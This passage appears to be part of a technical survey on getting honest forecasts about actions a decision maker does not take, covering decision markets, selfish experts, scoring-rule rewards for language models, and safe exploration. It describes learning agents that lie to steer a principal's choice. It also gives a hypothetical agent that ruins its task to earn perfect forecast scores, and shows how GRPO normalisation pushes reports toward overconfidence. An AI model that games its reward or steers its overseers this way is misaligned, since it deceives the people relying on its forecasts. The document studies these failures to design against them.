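In their 2022 simulations, Wang and Pfeiffer let programs learn to trade in a decision market by trial and error. The principal chooses between two urns and wants a "red-type" one. Two thirds of the balls in a red-type urn are red, compared with one third in a blue-type urn. Each round starts with a public probability that each urn is red-type. Each program then privately draws a ball from one urn, notes its color and puts it back.

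The agents trade by taking turns changing the current pair of probabilities. After the last trade, the principal chooses the urn with the higher probability 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It then learns only the chosen urn's type. Each agent receives its report's improvement in log score over the report it replaced, divided by the probability of choosing that urn.

An agent works with *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and calculates its report as a weighted sum of the previous report and the colors it has seen. It starts with random weights and adds some random noise to each report. After each score, it changes its weights in proportion to

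$$\text{inputs}\times(\text{score}-\text{baseline})\times\frac{\text{report}-\text{usual report}}{\text{variance of the noise}},$$

where the usual report is what it would have reported without the noise. If an unusually high report earned more than the baseline, the agent will give higher reports in similar situations. This is a policy-gradient method, so the agents respond to any steering that the score rewards.

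In this setting, an agent updates correctly by adding $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the previous log-odds for a red ball from that urn and subtracting the same amount for a blue one. Wang and Pfeiffer compared the market with a single agent that saw all the balls, and with an ideal observer that combined all the information correctly and always took the better urn. They ran versions with 3, 5, 9 and 15 balls, and measured the squared error of the final report for both urns, including the one the principal did not take.

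The error fell close to zero for both the market and the single agent, and the learned weights approached the correct ones. Both earned the principal slightly less than the ideal observer did, because the principal took the worse-looking urn 10% of the time. The single agent took longer to learn as the number of balls grew, but the market showed no such trend. In this small problem, agents that responded only to their own weighted scores learned to report honestly about untaken actions. The problem was easy for them, though, because a weighted sum could express the correct answer exactly.

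Wang and Pfeiffer then switched to the max rule, under which lying can increase an agent's reward. With one agent and one ball, most runs still ended in honest reporting. In other runs, the agent learned to understate the urn it had no ball from, so that the principal would choose the other urn and the agent would be rewarded for its information. It learned this only when the ball was red, although the lie would also have increased its reward when the ball was blue.

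Suppose the public probabilities are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2. A red ball from urn 1 raises its probability to 0.67. An honest agent gains no points, because the principal takes urn 2 and the agent has learned nothing new about that urn. If the agent lowers its report for urn 2 from 0.7 to just under 0.67, the principal takes urn 1, and the agent expects to gain 0.057 points. A blue ball lowers urn 1's probability to 0.33. The agent could again expect to gain 0.057, but only by reporting less than 0.33 for urn 2. If it lowers that report only to 0.5, the principal still takes urn 2, and the agent expects to lose 0.082. A program that improves in small steps would have to pass through lower expected scores to reach the gain in this case, so it usually stays honest.

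The honest runs under the max rule are weak reassurance, because they show only that a simple learner failed to find a profitable lie. A program with a better search method might find one. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using global optimization to look for such lies.

With three agents under the max rule, the first agent learned to overstate both urns. The later agents corrected for this, and the final reports were about as accurate as under the random rule. But the first agent earned far more than the others. Its exaggeration is at least partly reasonable, because the principal tends to take an urn when the later agents have drawn red balls from it. The first agent should allow for those draws in its report, as predictors with private information do under Hudson's zero-sum score.

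### Predictors that compete to be consulted again

Many forecasters work for influence instead of a payment for each forecast. A website that combines election polls may give more weight to pollsters with good records, and a company may keep using whichever model has done best. *Online learning* is the study of how a learner should combine such experts' forecasts over many rounds. The usual measure of the learner's performance is *regret*, its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

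*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who report whatever will raise their future weight. In the algorithms it considers, the learner multiplies an expert's weight after each event by a factor that depends on the report and the outcome. The expert therefore wants the highest expected factor, and honesty is always its best strategy exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule. The same holds for groups of experts who coordinate, because the group's expected total weight is highest when each member maximizes its own.

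The standard factor is $1-\eta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. This factor is proper when the loss is squared error, but with absolute error $|f-y|$ it rewards experts for claiming certainty, as the linear score does. The learner can avoid this by updating the weights with a proper rule even when the goal is low absolute error, but this has a drawback. The table gives the learner's long-run loss as a multiple of the best expert's, with both measured by absolute error.

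| Learner | Experts | Worst-case multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, standard weights | Honest | At most 2 |
| Deterministic, standard weights | Selfish | Can be as bad as 4 |
| Deterministic, proper weights | Selfish | At most 3.41 |
| Randomized, standard weights | Honest | 1 |
| Randomized, proper weights | Selfish | At most 2.62 |

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm of this kind can match with selfish experts the figures for honest ones. The worst cases are rather contrived. In a simulation with ten experts, the proper rules came within 0.3% of the best expert's loss after 200,000 rounds, while the standard rule, which received exaggerated reports, was still 14% worse.

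Their experts care about their absolute weight. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue that reputation is relative, so an expert cares about its *share* of the total weight, which is also the chance that the learner follows it next time. Under the standard algorithm, even squared error then fails to make honest reporting optimal. Suppose three experts have equal weights and the step size is 0.5. The first believes that an event has a 0.5 chance, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps gives it a larger share of the total. Its best report is therefore about 0.53, which reduces its loss if the event happens.

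Their remedy, *Weighted-Score Update* (WSU), changes the shares directly. If $\pi_i$ is expert $i$'s share and $\ell_i$ its loss, the new share is

$$\pi_i\left(1-\eta\Big(\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\Big)\right).$$

Each expert in effect bets a fraction $\eta$ of its share on having a smaller loss than the weighted average. The new shares still add up to 1. Each expert's new share falls linearly with its own loss, so the expert maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss. With a proper loss such as squared error, it does this by reporting its belief.

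### When the learner consults one expert at a time

WSU requires the learner to see every expert's report. In the *partial feedback* setting, the learner consults one expert per round and sees only that expert's report. Freeman and colleagues estimate the losses by inverse-probability weighting, assigning zero to every expert the learner didn't consult. A rarely consulted expert can then have such a large estimated loss that its share would become negative. To prevent this, their second algorithm, WSU-UX, sometimes consults an expert chosen uniformly at random.

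This keeps the experts honest but makes the regret bound much worse. The table compares the bounds for $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. The last three omit constant factors.

| Algorithm | What the learner doesn't observe | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| WSU | Nothing relevant | $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ |
| WSU-UX | Reports of unconsulted experts | $2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$ |
| WSU-UX with shifted losses | Reports of unconsulted experts | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ |
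| LB-Prod | Reports of unconsulted experts | $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ |
| TS-Prod | Reports of unconsulted experts | $\sqrt{KT}$ |

With ten experts and a million rounds, the WSU bound allows an average regret of about 0.003 per round, and the WSU-UX bound allows about 0.14. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) showed in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that WSU-UX has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, so a better proof couldn't close this gap.

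The last three rows come from *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024), which closed the gap with different algorithms. The simplest change multiplies the consulted expert's loss by $1-\eta/\tilde\pi_i$, where $\tilde\pi_i$ is that expert's chance of being consulted. This gives rarely consulted experts a small discount. The update is still linear in the loss, so honesty remains the best strategy. The discount slightly overcorrects the error that WSU-UX introduces by replacing the standard exponential update with a linear one.

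LB-Prod uses no inverse-probability weights. It lowers the consulted expert's share according to its actual loss and divides the lost share among the others in proportion to the squares of their shares. All the quantities stay bounded, and a rarely consulted expert's share changes slowly. TS-Prod's worst-case regret grows at the best rate possible even for experts who would be honest anyway, and its regret grows only with $\ln T$ when the losses come from a fixed distribution with one clearly best expert. Keeping experts honest therefore does not worsen the worst-case growth rate of regret, at least when each expert cares only about being consulted in the next round.

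WSU and WSU-UX both give experts that plan further ahead some reason to misreport, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. Their alternative, ELF-X, holds a lottery for each past event in which more accurate experts have better odds, and follows the expert that has won most often. Experts that plan ahead do best by reporting honestly under ELF-X, but Freeman and colleagues couldn't prove that it is no-regret. They tested their algorithms on forecasts of 267 American football games in a season. When given the same reports, WSU did almost exactly as well as a standard algorithm, WSU-UX did slightly worse than its standard counterpart, and ELF-X did worse than WSU. These tests reused existing forecasts, so they measure accuracy but not whether the algorithms would have changed what people reported. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness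 with non-myopic experts* (2025) continues the work on experts that plan ahead.

None of these algorithms deals with reports about untaken actions. The learner may not see every expert's report, but it always sees whether the event happened, and its choice of expert doesn't affect the event. By contrast, a principal choosing an action sees every forecast but only the outcome of the action it takes. If the consulted expert's advice determined the action, the incentive to steer the choice would return. In the A/B example, an expert that steered the learner to B would have a smaller expected loss, so the algorithm would give it a larger share.

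### Training language models to forecast

Researchers now use proper scores as rewards for language models, but mostly for forecasts that involve no choice between actions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, train a model to forecast real events such as policy decisions. The model searches an archive of news articles, reads some of them, can run calculations, and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward is the forecast's Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. The model forecasts each event on several dates, with access only to articles published by each date, so one event gives several training examples with different amounts of information.

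Ye and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market site Polymarket. The events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorized how they turned out. The table gives the results on events from March to May 2026. The Brier losses are sums over all the outcomes, and lower is better.

| Benchmark | Brier loss before | Brier loss after | Top choice correct before | Top choice correct after |
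|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | 51.3% | 57.9% |

On Forecast-Dojo, giving every outcome the same probability has a loss of 0.771, so the original model was only slightly better than knowing nothing.

A forecast can be bad because the model missed relevant evidence or because it misjudged what it found. Ye and colleagues show that the expected shortfall in score splits exactly into these two parts, the *information gap* and the *reporting gap*. Suppose the articles the model has read justify a probability of 0.6. The whole archive would justify either 0.9 or 0.3, and given what the model has read, these are equally likely. The model reports 0.7. Compared with a perfect reader of the whole archive, its expected shortfall under the Brier score is

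$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.7)^2+\tfrac12(0.3-0.7)^2 = 0.10.$$

The information gap is $0.3^2=0.09$ of this, and the reporting gap is $(0.6-0.7)^2=0.01$. To find out which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues had the original and trained models judge the evidence each other had collected. The trained model had improved at both collecting evidence and judging it.

A proper score can also stop rewarding honest predictions if the training method rescales it before updating the model. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which depends on the outcome.

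Suppose the evidence justifies 0.8, and the model's reports vary slightly around 0.8. If the event happens, their Brier scores are close together, because all the reports were nearly right. If it doesn't, the scores are about four times as spread out. Dividing by the spread therefore makes successes count four times as much as failures, relative to the proper score, and training pushes the reports towards

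$$\frac{0.8\times4}{0.8\times4+0.2\times1}\approx0.94.$$

As the reports rise, the imbalance grows, so the target keeps moving towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues leave out the division, and their comparison shows that including it worsens the Brier score but hardly changes how often the model's top choice is right, so someone who checked only the top choice would miss the problem. Inverse-probability weighting also divides the score, but by a number fixed before the outcome occurs, so it doesn't favor one outcome over another.

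The events had all been resolved before training, and the model couldn't choose which ones to forecast, so it couldn't raise its score by making an event more predictable. This is the safe case from the start of this section. It leaves open how such a model would behave as an adviser whose forecasts affect decisions, which is Hudson's third route. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model does choose which answer to give. But the reward for stated confidence covers only that answer, so it gives the model no incentive to be accurate about the answers it rejected.

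### Forecasts from runs that end early

Language models increasingly work as *agents* that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching for a product and buying it. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, evaluate agents that state at every step the probability that they will eventually succeed. They score each forecast against the final result with a proper scoring rule, then add up the scores using weights fixed in advance. When every run reaches its end, an agent can get the highest expected score only by forecasting honestly at every step.

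Many runs hit a limit on the number of steps first, and nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded. Raghu and colleagues show that the evaluator can still score the forecasts made so far. If $q$ is the chance that the agent would have succeeded from the point where it stopped, a forecast $F$ receives

$$q\,S(F,1)+(1-q)\,S(F,0).$$

This score is strictly proper, but only for the steps that took place. The evaluator can estimate $q$ by restarting the run many times from the stopping point, but this takes a lot of computation. Counting every interrupted run as a failure takes less, but it changes what the agent is predicting. If an agent has a 0.8 chance of eventually succeeding and, independently, a 0.5 chance of finishing within the limit, its best report is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, the chance that it finishes in time and succeeds.

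The exact method also assumes that stopping a run gives no information about its result. A fixed step limit satisfies this, but a monitor that halts runs when they seem to be failing doesn't. In experiments on four benchmarks, Raghu and colleagues found that rescaling an agent's stated probabilities could change its score a lot while hardly affecting measures that only check whether successful runs got higher probabilities than failed ones. Counting interrupted runs as failures, instead of scoring only the completed runs, could also change the conclusion.

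Each of these forecasts is about what will happen if the agent continues as usual, so the score doesn't test what the agent would predict for a step it decided against. Raghu and colleagues use the score to evaluate agents whose behavior is fixed. It would be risky as the only reward in training, because an agent controls its actions as well as its forecasts. Under the Brier score, an agent with a 70% chance of success expects $-0.21$ per forecast if it is honest. If it ruins the task at the first step and forecasts a 0% chance of success from then on, it gets a perfect score for every later forecast. A developer training on such forecasts would have to reward success as well, or prevent the forecasting score from influencing the agent's actions.

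## Exploring safely when dangerous actions cannot be tried

With rare exceptions, a principal must give every action some chance of being taken to get strictly honest forecasts about all of them from a single predictor. This conflicts with avoiding disasters, which requires ruling some actions out.

Suppose one action would be a disaster, and the principal takes it with probability 0.1% each time it decides. The chance of avoiding it over 1,000 decisions is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Lowering the probability to 0.001% reduces this to about 1%, but over 100,000 decisions it is about 63% again. At that probability, the principal would also have to multiply the score for the action by 100,000. As Hudson points out, a learning system needs more training data as these probabilities shrink, because its data almost never include the result of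 the rare action.

### Threats that nobody believes

Chen and colleagues note that the predictor only has to believe that the action will be drawn at random. The principal might therefore hope that threatening to take the dangerous action is enough, without ever taking it.

The predictor has reason to doubt such a threat. Suppose the disaster would cost \$10 million, and honest forecasts about the dangerous action are worth \$1,000 per decision. If the draw picks that action with 1,000 decisions still to come, ignoring the draw costs the principal at most \$1 million in lost honest forecasts, while following it costs \$10 million. A predictor that can work this out expects the principal to ignore the draw. The principal could keep the draws secret, but after 5,000 decisions without the dangerous action the predictor should be suspicious, since genuine draws would produce such a run less than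 1% of the time. A machine that carries out the draw automatically would make the threat credible, but then the disaster could happen.

Threats work even less well on a model that learns from its realized scores. If the principal never takes the dangerous action, the model never receives a penalty for a false forecast about it, so the threat has no effect on training.

### When the forecasts decide what is too dangerous

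A natural compromise is to randomize only over actions that look acceptable. We can add a third action, C, to the A/B example. A succeeds with probability 0.5, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. The principal never takes an action whose reported chance of success is 0.2 or less. It gives every other action a positive probability of being taken, and divides the Brier score by the probability it gave the action it took.

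The weights now cancel only for the acceptable actions, and the predictor's own report determines which actions are acceptable. The table shows the predictor's expected payment under the ordinary Brier score and under the same score with one point added, a change that earlier protected the predictor from losses.

| Report | Actions with some chance | Expected payment | With one point added |
|---|---|---|---|
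| Honest | A and B | −0.44 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 for A, otherwise honest | B | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.21 for C, otherwise honest | A, B and C | −0.51 | 2.49 |

With the ordinary Brier score, every acceptable action adds an expected loss, so the predictor gains by calling A too dangerous to try. The extra point turns this loss into an expected gain, so the predictor gains by calling C acceptable. The second lie is worse for the principal because it leads to the action that the rule was meant to exclude.

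A principal willing to reward successes can remove both temptations by selling the predictor shares in each action's success, at prices that start at 0.2. If the principal takes action $a$, which had probability $\pi_a$ and a reported chance $f_a$ above 0.2, it pays

$$\frac{(f_a-0.2)(2y-f_a-0.2)}{\pi_a}.$$

Each acceptable action then adds $(p_a-0.2)^2-(p_a-f_a)^2$ to the expected payment. An honest report adds 0.09 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the predictor expects to earn less if either is excluded. If it reports 0.3 for C, it expects to lose 0.04. It therefore has a strict incentive to be honest about A and B and to report some number no higher than 0.2 for C. This method has the usual drawbacks of paying for outcomes.

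### Competing predictors and partly random choice

Hudson obtains a similar result with an ordinary accuracy score and competing predictors. The motivating case is a system that proposes many possible actions, much as a language model proposes ways to continue a text. The developers can take only one action, so they have to train the system on forecasts of how the others would have turned out. They need those forecasts to be honest too, but don't want to try every proposal.

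The result, Theorem 12 in the preprint, assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and receive the zero-sum score. The principal judges each action by its most favorable forecast. The principal's choice can be random, but it must satisfy three conditions.

1. If one predictor makes its forecasts for a group of actions more favorable, and some action in the group had a chance before, then some action in the group still has one.
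2. If one predictor makes its forecast for an action less favorable, this alone doesn't take away another action's chance.
3. If a predictor changes its forecast for an action that has no chance either before or after, the probabilities of the other actions stay the same.

In every equilibrium, the principal then chooses each action with the same probability as if it knew the truth, and the predictors are honest about every action it chooses with positive probability. So a principal that would never take C if it knew the truth never has to take C, or even threaten to.

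Suppose the principal takes the best-looking action 95% of the time and divides the other 5% among the remaining actions that look better than 0.2. This rule meets all three conditions. A principal would violate the third if a pessimistic forecast for C, which it had already excluded, made it less likely to try B. With two predictors and the Brier score, the equilibria are as follows.

| Action | True chance of success | Probability of being taken | Possible forecasts in equilibrium |
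|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 95% | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 5% | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 0.2 |

The reasoning is the same as for Hudson's main theorem. If both predictors hid B, either could get it tested by telling the truth, and if both exaggerated C, either could tell the truth without changing the principal's choice.

The principal learns that C is too bad to try, which Hudson considers useful in itself. It doesn't learn whether C succeeds 5% of the time or never. The difference would matter if A and B became unavailable and the principal had to choose between C and doing nothing. As before, forecasts are more reliable for actions that narrowly miss the cutoff. If C's true chance of success were 0.18, only forecasts between 0.16 and 0.2 would be possible.

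Hudson calls this safe exploration, but it is safe only if the predictors already know which actions are dangerous. If they all wrongly believe that C has a 0.4 chance of success, they will honestly report that, and the principal will take C about one time in forty. The optimistic rule makes this problem worse when the predictors disagree, because one mistaken forecast is enough to make C look acceptable.

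A cautious principal might prefer to judge each action by its least favorable forecast, but this undermines the incentive for honesty. Suppose A is the best action and both predictors falsely report 0.1 for it. The principal excludes A, and neither predictor can change that by reporting honestly while the other still lies. The false reports are therefore an equilibrium in which the principal never takes its best action. Going by the most favorable forecast would keep a false alarm from excluding a good action, but it would also let one falsely reassuring forecast make a dangerous action look safe. A rule that uses a single forecast for each action can't prevent both errors.

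### Scoring forecasts of a stand-in

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid random choice by scoring forecasts of a *proxy* that the principal can observe whichever action it takes, rather than forecasts of the action's outcome. For example, a company choosing between two product lines might have market research on one of them. It asks experts to forecast what the research shows, scores them against it, and then picks the line that looks better. The company's choice doesn't affect the experts' scores, so they have no reason to steer it.

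In Wang and Pfeiffer's model, the principal and each agent receive a signal about one of the actions. The signal is favorable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An agent that gives an action a chance $p$ of success should therefore forecast a favorable signal with probability

$$\tfrac23p+\tfrac13(1-p)=\frac{1+p}{3}.$$

For A, with $p=0.5$, the honest forecast is 0.5. The principal can recover the chance of success from a forecast $f$ by calculating $3f-1$.

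Noise in the signal weakens the incentive to be honest. An agent that wants to make A's chance of success look like 0.2 has to forecast a 0.4 chance of a favorable signal, which lowers its expected Brier score by only $0.1^2=0.01$. A score based on A's outcome would have lowered it by 0.09. If the signal were favorable 51% of the time after a success and 49% after a failure, the penalty would fall to 0.000036. Honesty would still be strictly best, but almost any outside interest would outweigh the penalty.

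Full support is still necessary, but for the principal's signals instead of its actions. If the agents knew that the principal would only get a signal about A, they would have no reason to be honest about B. This is safer because getting a signal about an action can be harmless even if taking the action isn't. For example, an engineer can load a model of a bridge until it breaks without endangering any drivers.

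The stand-in also has to reflect whatever the predictor knows about the real outcome. Suppose a company scores forecasts about new drugs against tests on mice, and a predictor knows that one drug would poison people but that mice can break it down. The score rewards the predictor for forecasting a good result in mice, and the company learns nothing about the danger. This can't happen in Wang and Pfeiffer's model, because everyone's signals depend on the outcome in the same way. For a dangerous action, the principal may be unable to check this assumption, since that would require seeing the action's real outcome.

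A principal without a signal of its own can get one from the agents. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one agent a share of the profit in return for its signal, and asking the others to forecast that signal. Alternatively, the principal can ask two agents for their signals and reward them for agreeing. It must then use their answers on earlier tasks to penalize agents that agree regardless of what they see. Both versions fail if the agents who supply the signals collude with those who forecast them, and the second also fails if the two suppliers collude.

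In a simulation of the first version, three agents learned to forecast the principal's signal while the principal learned to choose between two actions. After about five million steps, the agents' forecasts had settled, and the principal chose as well as an ideal reasoner that saw every signal. But the principal chose at random while learning, because it had to find out what the signals and forecasts implied about success. A principal can avoid random choices from the start only if it already knows what they imply.

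### Honest forecasts without evidence

All these methods give the predictor a reason to report what it believes, but they can't elicit information it doesn't have. If nobody has ever tried C or anything like it, the predictor may have little evidence to go on, and it might honestly give C a 0.7 chance of success when the true chance is 0.05.

*Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, has this problem without any incentive to lie. The program keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and chooses well afterwards. When it takes the action, receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new situation $x'$, it moves the estimate towards

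$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the simplest version, only the estimate for the action taken changes.

As in the bandit problem, a program that always takes the action with the highest estimate, without exploring, may never correct an estimate that is too low. It corrects estimates that are too high, because it tries those actions and gets worse results than it predicted. But if the action is dangerous, the trial that corrects the estimate also causes the disaster.

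*Offline* reinforcement learning avoids this by learning only from records of past decisions. However, mistaken estimates for actions missing from the records never get corrected, whether they are too high or too low. These errors can also spread to other estimates, because the formula takes the maximum over all actions. Suppose a situation offers action A, worth 0.5, and an untried action C, which the program wrongly values at 0.7. With $\gamma=0.9$, the program values reaching that situation at 0.63 instead of 0.45, so it may pass up better options to get there.

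Guarantees for offline learning therefore usually require that the records cover the relevant actions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Two of the three terms in the bound are divided by a number $\lambda_0$ that measures coverage. If there is only one situation and the program keeps a separate estimate for each action, $\lambda_0$ is the probability that past decision makers took the action they chose least often. A probability of 0.1% multiplies those two terms by 1,000, just as it multiplies the weighted score. If nobody ever took some action, the bound guarantees nothing. Full support is therefore a condition for learning the truth too, even when the learner has no reason to lie.

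Many offline methods are pessimistic about untried actions. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) lowers the estimated values of actions that the records don't support. Batch-constrained Q-learning (Fujimoto et al., 2019) chooses only among actions similar to those in the records.

A principal can treat forecasts in the same way. Suppose A has succeeded in 50 of 100 trials and C in two of three. C has the higher success rate, but if the principal subtracts two standard errors from each rate, A gets 0.40 and C gets 0.12. The principal chooses A and learns nothing more about C. If C is the better action, this caution leads the principal to choose the worse one in every later decision.

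The principal, not the predictor, should make this deduction. A predictor that lowers its forecast for safety is no longer reporting its belief, and a proper score penalizes it. But the principal can't tell from a single probability how much evidence supports it. A predictor that has seen a thousand trials of one action and none of another might report 0.5 for both. The principal has to find out separately how much the predictor knows, for instance by checking which actions appear in its data.

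### Holding back and asking for help

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a learner that, in each situation, either abstains for a reward of 0 or follows an existing policy for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The idea is to act in familiar situations and abstain in unfamiliar ones. But if every situation is far from the learner's past data, Plaut proves that the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial, and its average loss compared with the best policy doesn't shrink to zero.

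A learner can do better if it can ask someone more experienced for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well later. Its agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, so it can learn to avoid dangerous actions without trying them. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less and less help. The agent must be able to tell which situations are unfamiliar, and what it learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones. The mentor must also already know what is dangerous, and a person may not know this about a new technology.

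### Agents that must test high promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take the opposite approach to untried actions. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory includes no claims about the rewards the other options would have given, so it avoids the question of what a prediction about an untaken action refers to.

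The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent when its promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* must meet two requirements.

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis outpromises it infinitely often, the agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises over these tests falls without limit.

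This rules out the lasting mistake in the 5-and-10 problem, where a program takes a \$5 bill because it falsely predicts that taking a \$10 bill would yield \$0. Suppose the two bills give rewards of 0.5 and 1, and an agent always takes the five and estimates 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1 always exceeds the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly the promised reward, so the total difference between reward and promise stays at zero and the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent has to raise its estimate to 1, and by the first requirement it then has to take the ten nearly every time.

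The agent doesn't have to try an action unless some hypothesis predicts that it is better than the agent's current choice. However, Oesterheld and colleagues usually include every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit, and some of these will predict a reward of 1 for the worst action available.

The proof that such agents exist constructs one as an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so those that earn less than they promise run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so a discredited one can always accumulate enough for another test.

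These tests can become very rare. An agent that tests a bad hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on runs only 20 tests in the first million rounds, which has a negligible effect on its average reward. This schedule is worthwhile if each test only wastes one round, because the agent never gets stuck with a false belief, but it would cause 20 deaths if each test killed someone.

The theory gives no protection if the first test of an action does irreversible harm. Suppose an agent tries C and destroys its chance of ever earning any reward again. It lowers its estimates to zero, tests hypotheses that predict higher rewards, and finds that they all fail. It then meets both requirements and counts as rational. The theory allows this because Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately study myopic agents, which ignore how their choices affect later decisions.

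A designer could leave out every hypothesis that recommends a dangerous action. This would keep the agent safe from those actions, but the agent would no longer be guaranteed to discover if one of them was harmless. Like Hudson's predictors, the designer would need to know which actions are dangerous before the agent has learned anything.

### Harm that averages hide

An action with a good average result can still be dangerous for some of the people affected. Li and colleagues give an example with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but each time two of the four patients do worse than they would have with medication. Using surgery the first time and medication the second lowers the total to 29 and the average *harm rate* from 1/2 to 1/4.

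The harm rate is the probability that an action leads to a worse outcome for a person than a chosen *reference action* would have. Li and colleagues multiply the estimated harm rate by a number $\beta$, chosen to reflect how much the principal wants to avoid harm, and subtract the result from each recorded outcome. They then apply a version of Q-learning to the adjusted records, so the program never experiments on patients.

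Harm in this sense depends on a case-specific counterfactual that even a randomized trial can't settle. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's two possible outcomes. If the outcomes follow normal distributions with means $r_S$ for surgery and $r_M$ for medication, the harm rate of surgery is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_M-r_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_M^2-2\rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_M}}\right),$$

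where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose surgery is better by one point on average, and both standard deviations are two points.

| Assumed correlation | Share of patients harmed by surgery |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

All five rows fit the same data. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change.

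They tested their method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with 60 monthly measurements each and four possible drug combinations. The table gives their estimates for a correlation of 0.5.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalty with $\beta=3$ | 5.317 | 0.126 |
| Penalty with $\beta=5$ | 5.085 | 0.109 |
| Penalty with $\beta=7$ | 4.901 | 0.065 |
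| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |

The largest penalty cuts the harm rate by about three quarters and the average outcome by about a fifth. Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable, which understates the loss. They also report the same harm rate for ordinary learning, 0.268, at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, although by their formula it should depend on the correlation. It is therefore unclear how well the results hold up when the assumed correlation changes.

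Whether a principal should make this trade is a question of values. A patient who can't know which group they belong to has a better expected outcome with surgery in both cases, and might reasonably choose it. The definition also treats medication and surgery differently. If medication is the reference action, a patient who receives it but would have done better with surgery doesn't count as harmed.
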